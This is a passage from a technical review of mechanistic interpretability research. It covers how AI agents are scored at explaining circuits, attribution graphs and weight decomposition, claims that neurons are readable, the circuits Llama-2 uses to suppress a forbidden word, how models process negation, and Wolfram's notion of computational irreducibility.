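| Tasks identified | 63 per cent | 75 per cent | 83 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Code that ran without errors | 52 per cent | 93 per cent | 80 per cent | 62 per cent |
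| Cost per circuit | $0.92 | $1.76 | $0.40 | Run on the researchers' own hardware |

The first row makes the agents look better than they are, because three of the categories apply only to MLPs and two only to heads. An agent that always chose the most common category for each type would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64 per cent. The descriptions are a better test. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also among the agents tested, both scored each description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the lower of the two scores counted. The best agents averaged slightly above 0.5.

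One of the circuits computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input c, x, a, it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP assigns 1 to each "x" and 0 to every other letter, and a head then averages these values by attending equally to all positions so far. An agent's description of the head got half credit because it gave the correct purpose but said that the head attends more to positions with an "x". If the head did that, the averages would be too high, and a head that attended only to "x" would return 1 whatever the fraction.

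In another circuit, a head counts how often each letter has appeared so far. The agent reported that the head mainly preserves local information by having each "c" attend to itself, and sometimes adds a weak, mostly inessential signal from a recent "c". This explanation has nothing to do with counting. It reads like a summary of attention patterns on a few inputs, and someone who didn't already know what the head does might well have accepted it.

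The agents' proposals usually followed from what they had observed, but their experiments were less reliable. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, though its tests more often left part of its proposal unchecked. Skipping the experiments lowered the description scores by at most 0.07, so most of what the agents got right came from observing and guessing.

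Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It identified the tasks as often as their own agent did with the same underlying model. But it intervened on the circuit in only 15 cases, and in four others it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. Naming the task correctly is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit.

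The researchers then studied Llama-3-8B, which was not built around a known program. They chose ten of its components that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers, and ran their own experiments to establish each one's role.

| Agent | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini's descriptions were by far the worst here, although it had written the best ones for the small circuits. It often said a component caused the answer because the component's output pointed towards it, even though removing the component changed nothing. Such misleading components are common in large models, so a benchmark of tidy circuits may reward an agent for habits that fail on those models.

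Claude handled one of the harder cases well. It first proposed that head L16H1 was the main carrier of the third number, but removing the head did no harm. It then proposed that L16H1 was a backup, and tested this by removing two other heads as well. The researchers' own measurements support this explanation. Suppressing those two heads left accuracy at 41 per cent, and suppressing L16H1 as well reduced it to 12 per cent. Without the second experiment, Claude might have concluded that L16H1 did nothing.

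An agent costs roughly a dollar or less per component, far less than a researcher. The remaining cost is checking the agent's descriptions, because if one in five is wrong and nothing shows which one, a researcher has to test all five.

### Scoring an agent without a known answer

For natural models there is usually no original program to check against, so researchers compare an agent's explanations with published ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for six published circuits, using an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent's explanations came fairly close to the human ones, but the paper also examines why that result is hard to trust.

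The published explanation may be wrong. Earlier researchers labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would get a lower score for disagreeing with the label.

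The agent may also know the answer already. When asked about the Mary and John circuit, Claude listed the circuit's heads by layer and number, along with their roles, without running any experiments. During the experiments, it didn't mention recognising the task, and it still made mistakes. To test how much it relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until more than 70 per cent of each result was noise, and then fell sharply. So the agent uses the evidence, but its steady accuracy before the fall could come from memory or from an ability to interpret noisy results. Khan and colleagues left the Mary and John circuits out of their benchmark because an agent might already know them.

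Agreement with a published explanation also doesn't measure how the agent reached its own. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component and tested its ideas on its own prompts, but a single request to the same model, with a fixed set of results in the prompt, matched the published explanations about as well. Either the extra experiments add little, or this scoring method can't detect what they add.

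Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They exchange the QK circuits and the OV circuits separately and define

distance = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between the model's predictions before and after the exchange. They then score a grouping of heads by whether each head is closer to its own group than to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. For Mary and John in GPT-2 Small, the human grouping scored 0.21, random groupings −0.28 and the agent's groupings 0.03 on average. On that circuit, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree better with the human one (a rank correlation of 0.74). For the same task in Pythia-160M the correlation was only 0.03.

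This test shows whether heads do the same thing, but not what they do. It could still be useful for Llama-2, where the number of rules depends on how many of the 28 heads can share one. Exchanging both circuits for all 378 pairs would take 756 runs per prompt and would require no new method. Pairs with small distances would be good candidates for a shared rule. Large distances would be harder to interpret, because heads in layers 18 and 31 receive different vectors and might need different weights to do the same thing.

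### Why heads and layers may be the wrong parts

Automation reduces the work of finding each rule, but it can't shorten a rule that is long because it describes the wrong unit. Developers fix the number and size of heads and MLPs before training, and nothing in training requires each one to do a single job. If one head does three unrelated things, its rule has to list all three. When a single job is spread over ten heads, a researcher has to write ten partial rules and then explain how they combine.

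Bushnaq and colleagues make this argument for neurons, heads and whole layers. For example, they found that a single pair of weight parts produces previous-token attention in several heads, so one function is spread across heads. The variety among Llama-2's suppressor heads is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it.

Changing the units may not reduce the total description length, because smaller parts need more connections between them. Software also has to find the new parts, and its errors leave gaps in the explanation.

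### Feature circuits and attribution graphs

The most widely used alternative to heads and MLPs is to describe the vectors inside the model in terms of features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions d_i and rewrites each vector x as a sum of a few of them:

x = Σ_i f_i d_i + error

The number f_i measures how strongly feature i is present, and most of these numbers are zero for any given x. People or language models then name each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. The nodes of a feature circuit are features, such as "a US state" or "a forbidden word", instead of whole components, such as "the MLP in layer 20". Researchers rank these features by their effect on the output, much as they rank heads.

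Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), also replace part of the computation. A transcoder is a network that reads what an MLP reads and learns to produce what the MLP writes, using only a few active features at a time. The researchers put transcoders in place of the MLPs and run the result on one prompt. They hold the attention weights and the rescaling factors fixed at their values from the original model's run. With these fixed, the input to every feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution becomes a link in the graph:

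strength of link = activity of the earlier feature × fixed weight between the two

Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce enters the graph as error nodes, which affect later features but have no explanation.

The resulting graph is usually too large to read. Software removes the weak links, and then a person groups related features by hand. For the Golden Gate Bridge, they might merge features that respond to San Francisco, bridges and western states into one labelled "California". This takes judgement, so two people may group the same graph differently. A graph also describes only one prompt, so someone who wants a rule for a behaviour has to compare many graphs.

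The fixed attention weights are the most serious limit in the case of the forbidden word. A standard attribution graph could show a signal travelling from "California" in the system prompt through L18H9 to a lower score for "California". Because the graph treats attention weights as given, it wouldn't explain why L18H9 attends to that word, which is the part the Llama-2 researchers couldn't explain.

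Bushnaq and colleagues object that a transcoder computes its output in a different way from the MLP it replaces. Matching the MLP's outputs on the transcoder's training texts doesn't show which of the model's own weights produce them. This makes it hard to use the explanation to edit the model or to predict what the model will do on other kinds of text. Features also tend to split into several narrower ones when the list of directions is longer, so the number of parts depends partly on a setting the researcher chose.

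Replacing the MLPs may not be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that an MLP's own neurons, the numbers to which it applies its non-linear function, describe its activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. They used this result to trace circuits directly on neurons. These circuits belong to the original model, so they have no approximation error from a substitute MLP.

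### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues keep the original computation by dividing the weights instead of the vectors. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each part c measures how far its input points along the direction V_c and outputs that amount along the direction U_c. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, one part takes 8,192 numbers to describe, while the whole matrix takes about 16.8 million. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for a model that represents more features than it has dimensions. An extra term makes up any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights.

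Many sets of parts add up to the same matrix, so the method needs further requirements to choose among them. As few parts as possible should be necessary on any given input, and removing the others in any combination should have little effect on the output. The second requirement also rules out lookup tables. Suppose that on some input one part raises the logit of "California" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removed every supposedly unused part at once would count both as unused. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, which shows that they were active. There are too many combinations to try them all, so during training the software searches for the partial removals that change the output most, and adjusts the parts until even these change it little.

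The researchers compared their parts with transcoders on their small four-layer language model. Under standard training objectives, the parts reproduced the model's behaviour better for a given number of active parts, were about as easy to interpret, and split less. The researchers also rewrote by hand some of the weights used to predict emotions and got the change in behaviour they intended. This is a demanding test, because an edit based on a plausible but wrong account of the weights would probably have produced a different change.

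This approach comes closest to what the Llama-2 researchers needed, since it analyses attention with the same tools it uses for MLPs and doesn't hold the attention weights fixed. It moves some of the work from people to computers, which have to train the decomposition before anyone can interpret a part. People still have to name the parts and work out how they interact.

### Models with few connections

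Developers could also train a model to be easier to explain. OpenAI did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, which appears on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of models. Training forces most of the model's weights to be exactly zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron has few inputs and outputs, and a person can follow the connections that remain. In an ordinary model, nearly every possible connection has a nonzero weight, so the researcher has to decide which ones are small enough to ignore.

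However, the explanation applies only to the sparse model. If a sparse model avoids a forbidden word by a simple procedure, Llama-2 may still use a different one. Sparse models also need more computing power to reach the same performance, so developers have little reason to deploy them. They may be most useful as a source of hypotheses. A researcher could work out how a sparse model recognises a ban and then look for the same steps in Llama-2, which would be quicker than searching without a hypothesis.

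### The claim that neurons are already readable

All of these methods assume that the model's own units are hard to read. The usual evidence for neurons is that many respond to seemingly unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a model with more concepts than neurons represents several unrelated concepts in each neuron.

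On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Based on an audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative direction in which a neuron can respond) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length in his newsletter thezvi, notes that it reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

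Cammarata had helped establish the older view by co-writing a 2020 study of InceptionV1, an image model, in which one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

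He attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron acquires related uses as training goes on. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to a mix of the letters "pr", encoded web addresses and Bengali text, until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" in both. On this view, a neuron can seem to respond to unrelated things because the observer lacks the right concept. Similarly, a comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an earlier Alignment Forum post, suggests that a researcher who has never studied thermodynamics might fail to recognise a direction that tracks entropy.

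The essay's figures are hard to compare with earlier ones. In 2023, when Cammarata worked on the problem at OpenAI, his team counted 5,203 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 1.7 per cent, as interpreted because their written explanations captured more than half of the variation in their activity. With newer AI tools, he now finds that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the increase isn't due to chance, but the standard has changed. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test if its explanation describes what it responds to but not how strongly. Mowshowitz also says that the increase isn't like for like.

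The 90 per cent estimate therefore depends on how one decides whether a neuron has one main job. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that a technical companion paper is still to come. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said the definition is too loose and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

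With a loose definition, a clever reader can find a common thread in many lists, including lists of unrelated things. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, which is sympathetic to the essay, invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then suggests that the link is that Italy makes them all. One control would be to mix the strongest examples of two randomly chosen neurons and use the same tools to look for one main job. If they often found one, the 90 per cent figure would mean little. A second check would be to write the description first and then use it to predict the neuron's response to new inputs, the standard McDougall and colleagues applied to copy suppression.

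There is also evidence that examining InceptionV1's neurons one at a time misses some features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the model's early layers and found curve detectors that researchers had not seen in any single neuron, filling gaps in the known set. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. This doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, but a complete account of a layer may need features that are spread over several neurons, even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

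### What readable neurons would save

If the audit is right and Llama-2's neurons are as readable as Qwen's, software could label nearly all of the 77,056 neurons in the suppression circuit's 7 MLPs. If it could not label 2 to 4 per cent of them, about 1,500 to 3,100 neurons would have no label. That would be a large advance on the current account, in which these MLPs matter but nobody has analysed them.

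Turning a list of neuron labels into a circuit still requires finding which neurons take part in the behaviour and how they affect one another. The results of Arora and colleagues suggest that there may be few relevant neurons, but even small gaps in understanding add up. If a behaviour runs through 20 neurons and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of not being understood, there is only a 54 per cent chance that all 20 are understood.

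Labels also tend to describe what makes a neuron respond, but a circuit explanation also has to cover what the neuron then does. Cammarata says he now thinks of neurons less as detectors than as control flow, letting some things through and keeping others out. If so, a label such as "V shape" or "forbidden word" covers only the input half of the rule, and someone has to work out the other half from the neuron's effects on later components. Nanda raises a related problem, which is that correct labels for individual neurons can fail to show what the neurons do in combination. In his hypothetical example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a harmful plan only when a neuron for socks is also active.

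Cammarata expects the work to get easier over time, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. He thinks explaining a whole network might be easier than explaining only the part one cares about. He calls his most optimistic conclusions highly speculative, and nobody has yet shown by measurement that the time per neuron falls as more neurons are explained.

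For the forbidden word, attention is the larger obstacle, since 28 of the 35 components are heads. Readable neurons would help indirectly. L18H9 reads from 18 earlier MLPs, which have about 198,000 neurons in total. If a few of these neurons responded to banned words, researchers could name something that the token tables couldn't express. They would still have to show that the head's query and key use those neurons, and explain what the earlier heads contribute. Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, doesn't expect one tool to do everything. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly tractable and looks to weight decomposition for attention. Bushnaq and colleagues demonstrated that method on a full language model about a hundredth the size of the smallest Llama-2.

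## What a circuit-level explanation leaves out

If researchers found a correct rule for each of the 35 components in Llama-2 that suppress a forbidden word, such as "California", they could use the components' inputs to calculate how the model lowers that word's score. They still wouldn't know how the model picks out the word to suppress, why it gives one replacement answer and not another, or what the same components do on other kinds of text. They also couldn't explain the components that raise the forbidden word's score.

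### How the suppressor heads find their target

Wang and colleagues found that each of the nine top suppressor heads they plotted attends to the forbidden word more when it is the right answer than when it isn't. Heads further down the ranking attend to the word less and show no such difference. The top heads therefore seem to depend on two pieces of information from earlier in the model: that the prompt forbids "California", and that "California" answers the question.

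The layout of the prompt limits where the second piece can come from. The ban is in the system prompt, before the question, and each position in Llama-2 receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at "California" in the ban is therefore the same whether the question is about the Golden Gate Bridge or the Eiffel Tower. Earlier layers can mark the word as forbidden there, but they can't mark it as the right answer. The extra attention to right answers probably comes from the query at the last position, which can draw on the question. (Attention weights sum to one, so the other words in the prompt could also affect it by competing less strongly.)

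This is compatible with the finding that a query from a run forbidding the right answer also works with a key from a run forbidding another word, because that finding is a correlation across facts, which can be strong even if attention is lower for every fact in the mixed run. A head might attend to any forbidden word, and attend more strongly if the model expects that word. One could test this by keeping the ban on "California" and replacing the question with one of the same length that has a different answer. The key would stay the same, so it couldn't cause any change in attention.

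First-order patching measures neither piece of information, because it leaves out any effect a component has through later ones. To account for the right answer, Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that describes factual recall in three steps. MLPs add information about the subject at the subject's position, information about the relation moves to the last position, and attention heads in later layers extract the answer. Wang and colleagues don't trace how the result enters the suppressor heads' queries. Without knowing this, we can't predict how strongly Llama-2 will suppress an answer to which it assigns only moderate probability.

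A ban can also work without naming the word. Some of Ramnauth and Scassellati's instructions ruled out a concept indirectly, and the concept could often still be recovered from the models' internal vectors even when the models avoided mentioning it. They suggest that a model may have to keep representing the concept in order to avoid it, although recovering a concept from a vector doesn't show that the model uses it. A rule that starts with a head attending to the forbidden word can't explain these cases, because the word isn't in the prompt.

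### Where the replacement answer comes from

When "Football" is the forbidden word, the model also skips close variants such as "Futbol" and answers "Tennis", the next candidate in its usual ranking. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the suppressor heads are the main part of the mechanism, since the model seems to build its usual ranking and then suppress the top candidates.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* provides similar evidence that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also moves towards a forbidden answer before moving away from it. Rana used the logit lens to follow the forbidden word's probability through the model's 28 layers on prompts where the model was confident of the word. When the ban worked, the probability rose until around layer 25 and then fell, ending at 0.22 on average, compared with 0.93 without the ban.

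A circuit for suppression explains only the last part of this process. To predict "Tennis", we also need to know how the model builds the ranking and how far down that ranking the suppression reaches. The study's measure doesn't test either, because it tracks only the log-odds of the right answer.

In the table's invented example, a set of components divides the weight of "Football" by 1,000 and leaves every other word's weight unchanged.

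| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 90 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| Futbol | 4 per cent | 39.6 per cent |
| FOOT | 3 per cent | 29.7 per cent |
| Tennis | 2 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| All others | 1 per cent | 9.9 per cent |

The odds of "Football" fall from 9 to 0.009, a thousandfold reduction that is close to the study's average. By that measure, these components would look like a nearly complete circuit, but they would make the model answer "Futbol". Comparing the circuit's top answer with the full model's would reveal the error.

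Ramnauth and Scassellati found that, in longer responses, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care instead. A ranking of candidates for one word doesn't explain this change of topic.

### Suppressing one answer or building another

Calling a circuit a "suppression circuit" also assumes that it works by lowering an answer's score. A model can instead avoid an answer by raising the scores of the alternatives. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested which of these happens when a prompt contains the word "not".

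Their prompts have the form "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The word "not" alone gives no information about the answer, so the model has to combine it with "amphibian". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model promotes animals in general and then lowers the scores of amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it forms a representation of "not an amphibian", which then promotes answers such as "dog". Earlier studies of negative heads, including the work on copy suppression, had supported the suppression hypothesis.

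The dataset has 162 questions in four phrasings each, or 648 pairs of prompts. The positive prompt in each pair says "indeed" where the negative one says "not". A model passes the positive prompt if it gives "frog" a higher logit than "dog", and the negative prompt if it does the reverse. Zhou and colleagues tested six models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, none of which had further training to follow instructions.

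| Model | Accuracy on positive prompts | Accuracy on negative prompts | Accuracy on negative prompts with late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 per cent | 50.5 per cent | 67.8 per cent |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 per cent | 57.6 per cent | 65.4 per cent |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 per cent | 55.7 per cent | 64.2 per cent |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 per cent | 49.7 per cent | 66.1 per cent |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 per cent | 45.2 per cent | 65.9 per cent |
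| OLMo-2 | 96.3 per cent | 54.0 per cent | 68.7 per cent |

The models do little better than chance on the negative prompts, but in at least 95 per cent of pairs "not" improved the position of "dog" relative to "frog", as it should. This test is easy to pass, because even a tiny shift counts.

Some of the errors come from attention heads in the middle and later layers, which promote words associated with "amphibian" whether or not the prompt negates it. To disable these heads, the researchers allowed the last position to attend only to itself and to the first token of the text, from a chosen layer onwards. These two positions already receive 64 to 80 per cent of its attention on average. The last column of the table gives the result for whichever starting layer worked best, which slightly overstates the gains, but that choice alone can't explain gains of more than 14 points in four of the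 six models. Accuracy on positive prompts had already nearly reached its normal level by that layer. With these heads disabled, the models still got about a third of the negative prompts wrong, so the heads can't be the only cause of the errors.

The researchers then traced how negation works in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Early attention layers move information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". By layer 4, a simple classifier can tell almost perfectly from the vector at that position whether the prompt contains "not". Attention in the middle layers then carries the combined meaning to the last position. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on negative prompts fell sharply when the researchers disabled attention around layer 14 and rose when they disabled it around layer 17.

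Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the middle layers' attention output to see which tokens it promoted and suppressed. For "not gas" the output promoted "solid", for "not in Asia" it promoted "America", and for "not located near the ocean" it promoted "inland". They then had another language model check the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed tokens in each of nine layers. It found promoted words related to the negated meaning in more than 80 per cent of examples, and suppressed words related to the original meaning in just over 30 per cent. Both kinds of evidence peaked at layer 14. Later MLPs turn the constructed meaning into specific answers. For operating systems that are not open source, one feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

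Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models do both but mainly construct the negated meaning. Someone who looked only for components that lower the score of "frog" would therefore have missed the main part of the mechanism.

The two percentages, however, count examples with at least one related word among 90 tokens, so they don't measure how much each part contributes. A match for the negated meaning is also easier to find, because far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia". Running the same search on the output for positive prompts would show how many matches arise by chance. The evidence from MLP features is also limited, since a manual check of about 20 examples found interpretable features that promote the answer in only 8.

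A logit difference can't settle the question either. If "not" lowers the "frog" logit by 1 and raises the "dog" logit by 3, the difference changes by 4, just as it would if the "frog" logit fell by 4 and the "dog" logit stayed the same. A better comparison would measure each word's logit against the average for unrelated words.

The same ambiguity affects the 35 Llama-2 components, because raising the scores of other states also lowers the log-odds of "California". A head such as L31H27, which barely attends to the forbidden word, could be in the ranking because it promotes alternatives. But the replacement answers suggest that suppression is the main mechanism in this task. If the model built a representation of "not Football" and promoted whatever fitted it, we would expect the order of the other candidates to change, and "Tennis" would not come next so reliably. The tasks also differ,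 since a ban on a word is an instruction about what to say, while "not an amphibian" describes the answer.

### A broader rule behind a narrow task

Researchers usually name a component after the task they were studying when they found it, and the name can be too narrow. GPT-2 Small's head L10H7 was called a "negative name mover" in the study of sentences about Mary and John. Other researchers had described "anti-induction" heads, which lower the score of the token that would continue a repeated sequence.

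McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several GPT-2 and Pythia models on two tasks, one involving names and the other involving repeated sequences of random tokens. Among heads with positive scores on both, the scores were strongly correlated, even though the tasks look like separate specialised jobs. Copy suppression would explain this, because in both tasks the model predicts a token that already appears in the text.

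The correlation is weaker evidence than the detailed work on L10H7. A head with a large output may score high on many tasks, and the comparison excludes heads that suppress on only one of the two tasks. The correlation is still a reason to test a proposed role on a task that shares only the suspected rule with the first.

Mistaking a general head for a specialised one can lead to a bad intervention. Someone who thought L10H7 was a name head might delete it, because removing it improves GPT-2's performance on the names. But the head also lowers the model's confidence across ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues found that removing its direct effect was enough to change GPT-2 Small from overconfident overall (giving its predictions higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies) to underconfident.

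A circuit can also be too narrow because the researchers used only one template. Circuits found on different phrasings of a task sometimes share almost no connections, and Wu and colleagues found no strong evidence that training models with sparse weights solves this. Even a component that appears in the circuits for two phrasings may play a different role in each. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports heads in Gemma-2 2B that belong to the circuits for two name templates but respond to almost entirely different signals in each.

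Other circuits change little when the prompt is reworded. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested the effect of rewording the instructions given to models that rate texts. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits found before and after rewording shared 74.9 per cent of their combined edges. Circuits found from two halves of the same data shared 65 to 70 per cent, so rewording changed the circuit no more than a new sample would.

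*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject-verb agreement that works on several templates and on natural sentences. The circuit scored 83 per cent for sufficiency on one template and 81 to 88 per cent on most altered versions of it, but it did not carry over when an adverb came just before the verb. Activations from other templates worked in the simplest template, but not the other way round.

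We can't tell from a circuit's score on one template whether it will work on another. Wang and colleagues used a single template for all their Llama-2 prompts, with the ban before the question. If the question came first, the vector at "California" in the ban could already contain information about the answer, the suppressor heads might recognise the right answer in a different way, and the list of 35 components might change.

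Sharkey and colleagues argue that researchers have deliberately studied tasks that are easy to define and trace, which makes finding circuits look easier than it is for an arbitrary behaviour. They also point out that a circuit can match the model's average behaviour on a task but approximate it poorly on individual prompts.

### Components that push the other way

Researchers who look only for components that help produce a behaviour will miss those that hold it back. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small favoured "Google" over "Apple" on 96 per cent of 10,000 prompts of this kind. Several heads promote the word from the false statement, and two others, L10H7 and L11H10, supply about 70 per cent of the total contribution against it. Ablating both reduced the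 share of prompts on which the model favoured "Apple" from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent.

A circuit containing only the heads that promote "Google" would favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. It would also leave out the two heads most useful for changing the answer, which attend to "Google" and lower its score but do little to promote "Apple". Suppression is the larger part of the mechanism in this task, whereas Zhou and colleagues found the reverse for negation, so the balance between suppressing one answer and promoting another has to be measured for each task.

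Some search methods avoid this omission. EAP-IG ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores, so it can keep an edge that lowers the score of the right answer. Sharkey and colleagues still list negative and backup components among the unsolved problems of circuit discovery, because a search that maximises performance on a task does not favour parts that reduce it.

In the forbidden-word task, the ban itself may push the model towards the forbidden word, because mentioning a word can make a model more likely to say it. Rana found that the ban raised the word's probability in 27 per cent of failures and 13 per cent of successes. Of 1,004 prompts on which the word had less than a 20 per cent chance without a ban, the model failed on 62. The ban raised the word's probability on those 62 by an average of 0.41. Some rise was inevitable among these failures, because a prompt counted as a failure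 only if the forbidden word appeared in the model's most likely answer. The filters in the Llama-2 study removed all cases of this kind, so a circuit found on the remaining prompts can't show when a ban will make the word more likely.

### Small circuits and partial explanations

A more fundamental objection is that a small circuit may be the wrong thing to look for. *Minimizing components used per input ≠ Minimizing number of global components* argues that researchers minimise the number of parts active on each input because this gives a short explanation for that input, but the model may combine hundreds of parts every time it runs. People understand operating systems even though a single task may involve thousands of parts, because the total number of parts is manageable and each does something understandable. On this view, researchers should aim for a short list of parts for the whole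 model and accept that many will be active at once.

A reply to the post disputes the claim that models have no reason to use few parts at a time. The known ways for a layer to perform more computations than it has neurons work only if few of those computations are active on any input. This is a reason to expect some sparsity, but "few" may still be a lot for a person to follow. Even 1 per cent of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 MLP neurons is about 370.

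Pruning can also make a circuit small by removing parts the model needs. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* examines the pruning method OpenAI used to find circuits in models with few connections. It largely reproduces the finding that these models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones, and the circuits look interpretable. But the same method achieved a low error on a nonsense task. Some parts played different roles in the pruned circuit than in the full model, and important attention patterns could be missing from the circuit. A readable circuit that performs well may therefore be partly a product of the pruning.

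An incomplete explanation can still be useful in practice. Ortu and colleagues didn't need to know how GPT-2 Small stores the fact about Apple to make the true answer beat the false one more often. They multiplied the attention from L10H7 and L11H10 to the false answer by five, which changed 2 of the model's 33,264 attention values. This raised the share of prompts on which the true answer won from 4 to 50 per cent. They chose the best of four multipliers, but that choice can't explain an increase this large.

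A fuller account would have shown that strengthening these heads can also suppress a true answer in the prompt. A partial explanation was enough to find the change, but predicting where it would do harm requires the more general rule.

Partial explanations can also predict failures better than successes. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared sums written in numerals with the same problems in three verbal formats. Models almost always got a verbal problem wrong when they didn't use their circuit for numerals, but they could also fail when they did use it. We would expect this if the circuit is necessary for a right answer but other components also matter.

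Even a cruder explanation may be enough for some purposes. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a monitor that can't distinguish features that recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it. It would raise false alarms but could still flag the dangerous cases.

A similar test for the forbidden word would check whether bans fail when the strongest suppressor heads barely attend to the word. It would have to measure individual heads, because an average over all heads could hide a large difference in the few that suppress the word. When Rana averaged over all heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on prompts where the model was confident of the forbidden word, the word received 1.1 per cent of the attention in failures and 1.2 per cent in successes. That difference is too small to be of much use for prediction.

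## Whether a failed explanation shows that no short one exists

The researchers who studied the forbidden word couldn't fully explain how even one suppressor head decides where to attend. Their methods may have been too weak. Another possible reason, which they offered only as a conjecture, is that some behaviours of language models are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict them without running the whole model. They suggested that avoiding a single word may be one such behaviour. If a behaviour has no simple explanation, more time and computing power won't produce one, and researchers should work on something else.

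### Long computations and long explanations

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting its behaviour takes almost as many steps of computation as the system itself goes through. His examples are cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. One family uses three colours, numbered 0 to 2, and a cell's next colour depends only on the sum of its own number and its two neighbours' numbers. The sum can take seven values, so a list of seven colours defines the whole rule. Some of these rules produce repeating patterns, which make it possible to work out the thousandth row directly. Wolfram shows another rule that seems to have no shortcut, which would mean that finding the thousandth row requires computing every row before it.

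That rule is still only seven entries long. Wolfram suspects that the rules behind complex behaviour are often extremely simple, and that the effort lies in working out their consequences. His definition concerns the number of steps a prediction takes, whereas the Llama-2 researchers were worried about the length of an explanation. A behaviour can have one of these problems without the other. For example, this is a short rule for predicting Llama-2's replacement answers: take the model's ranking under an irrelevant ban, skip the forbidden word and its variants, and read off the next word. The rule saves no computation, because someone has to run the model to get the ranking.

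Wolfram also considers practically every system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple to be irreducible, and *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* connects machine learning with irreducibility. If he is right, the label fits nearly everything a language model does, so researchers can't use it to decide which behaviours to give up on explaining.

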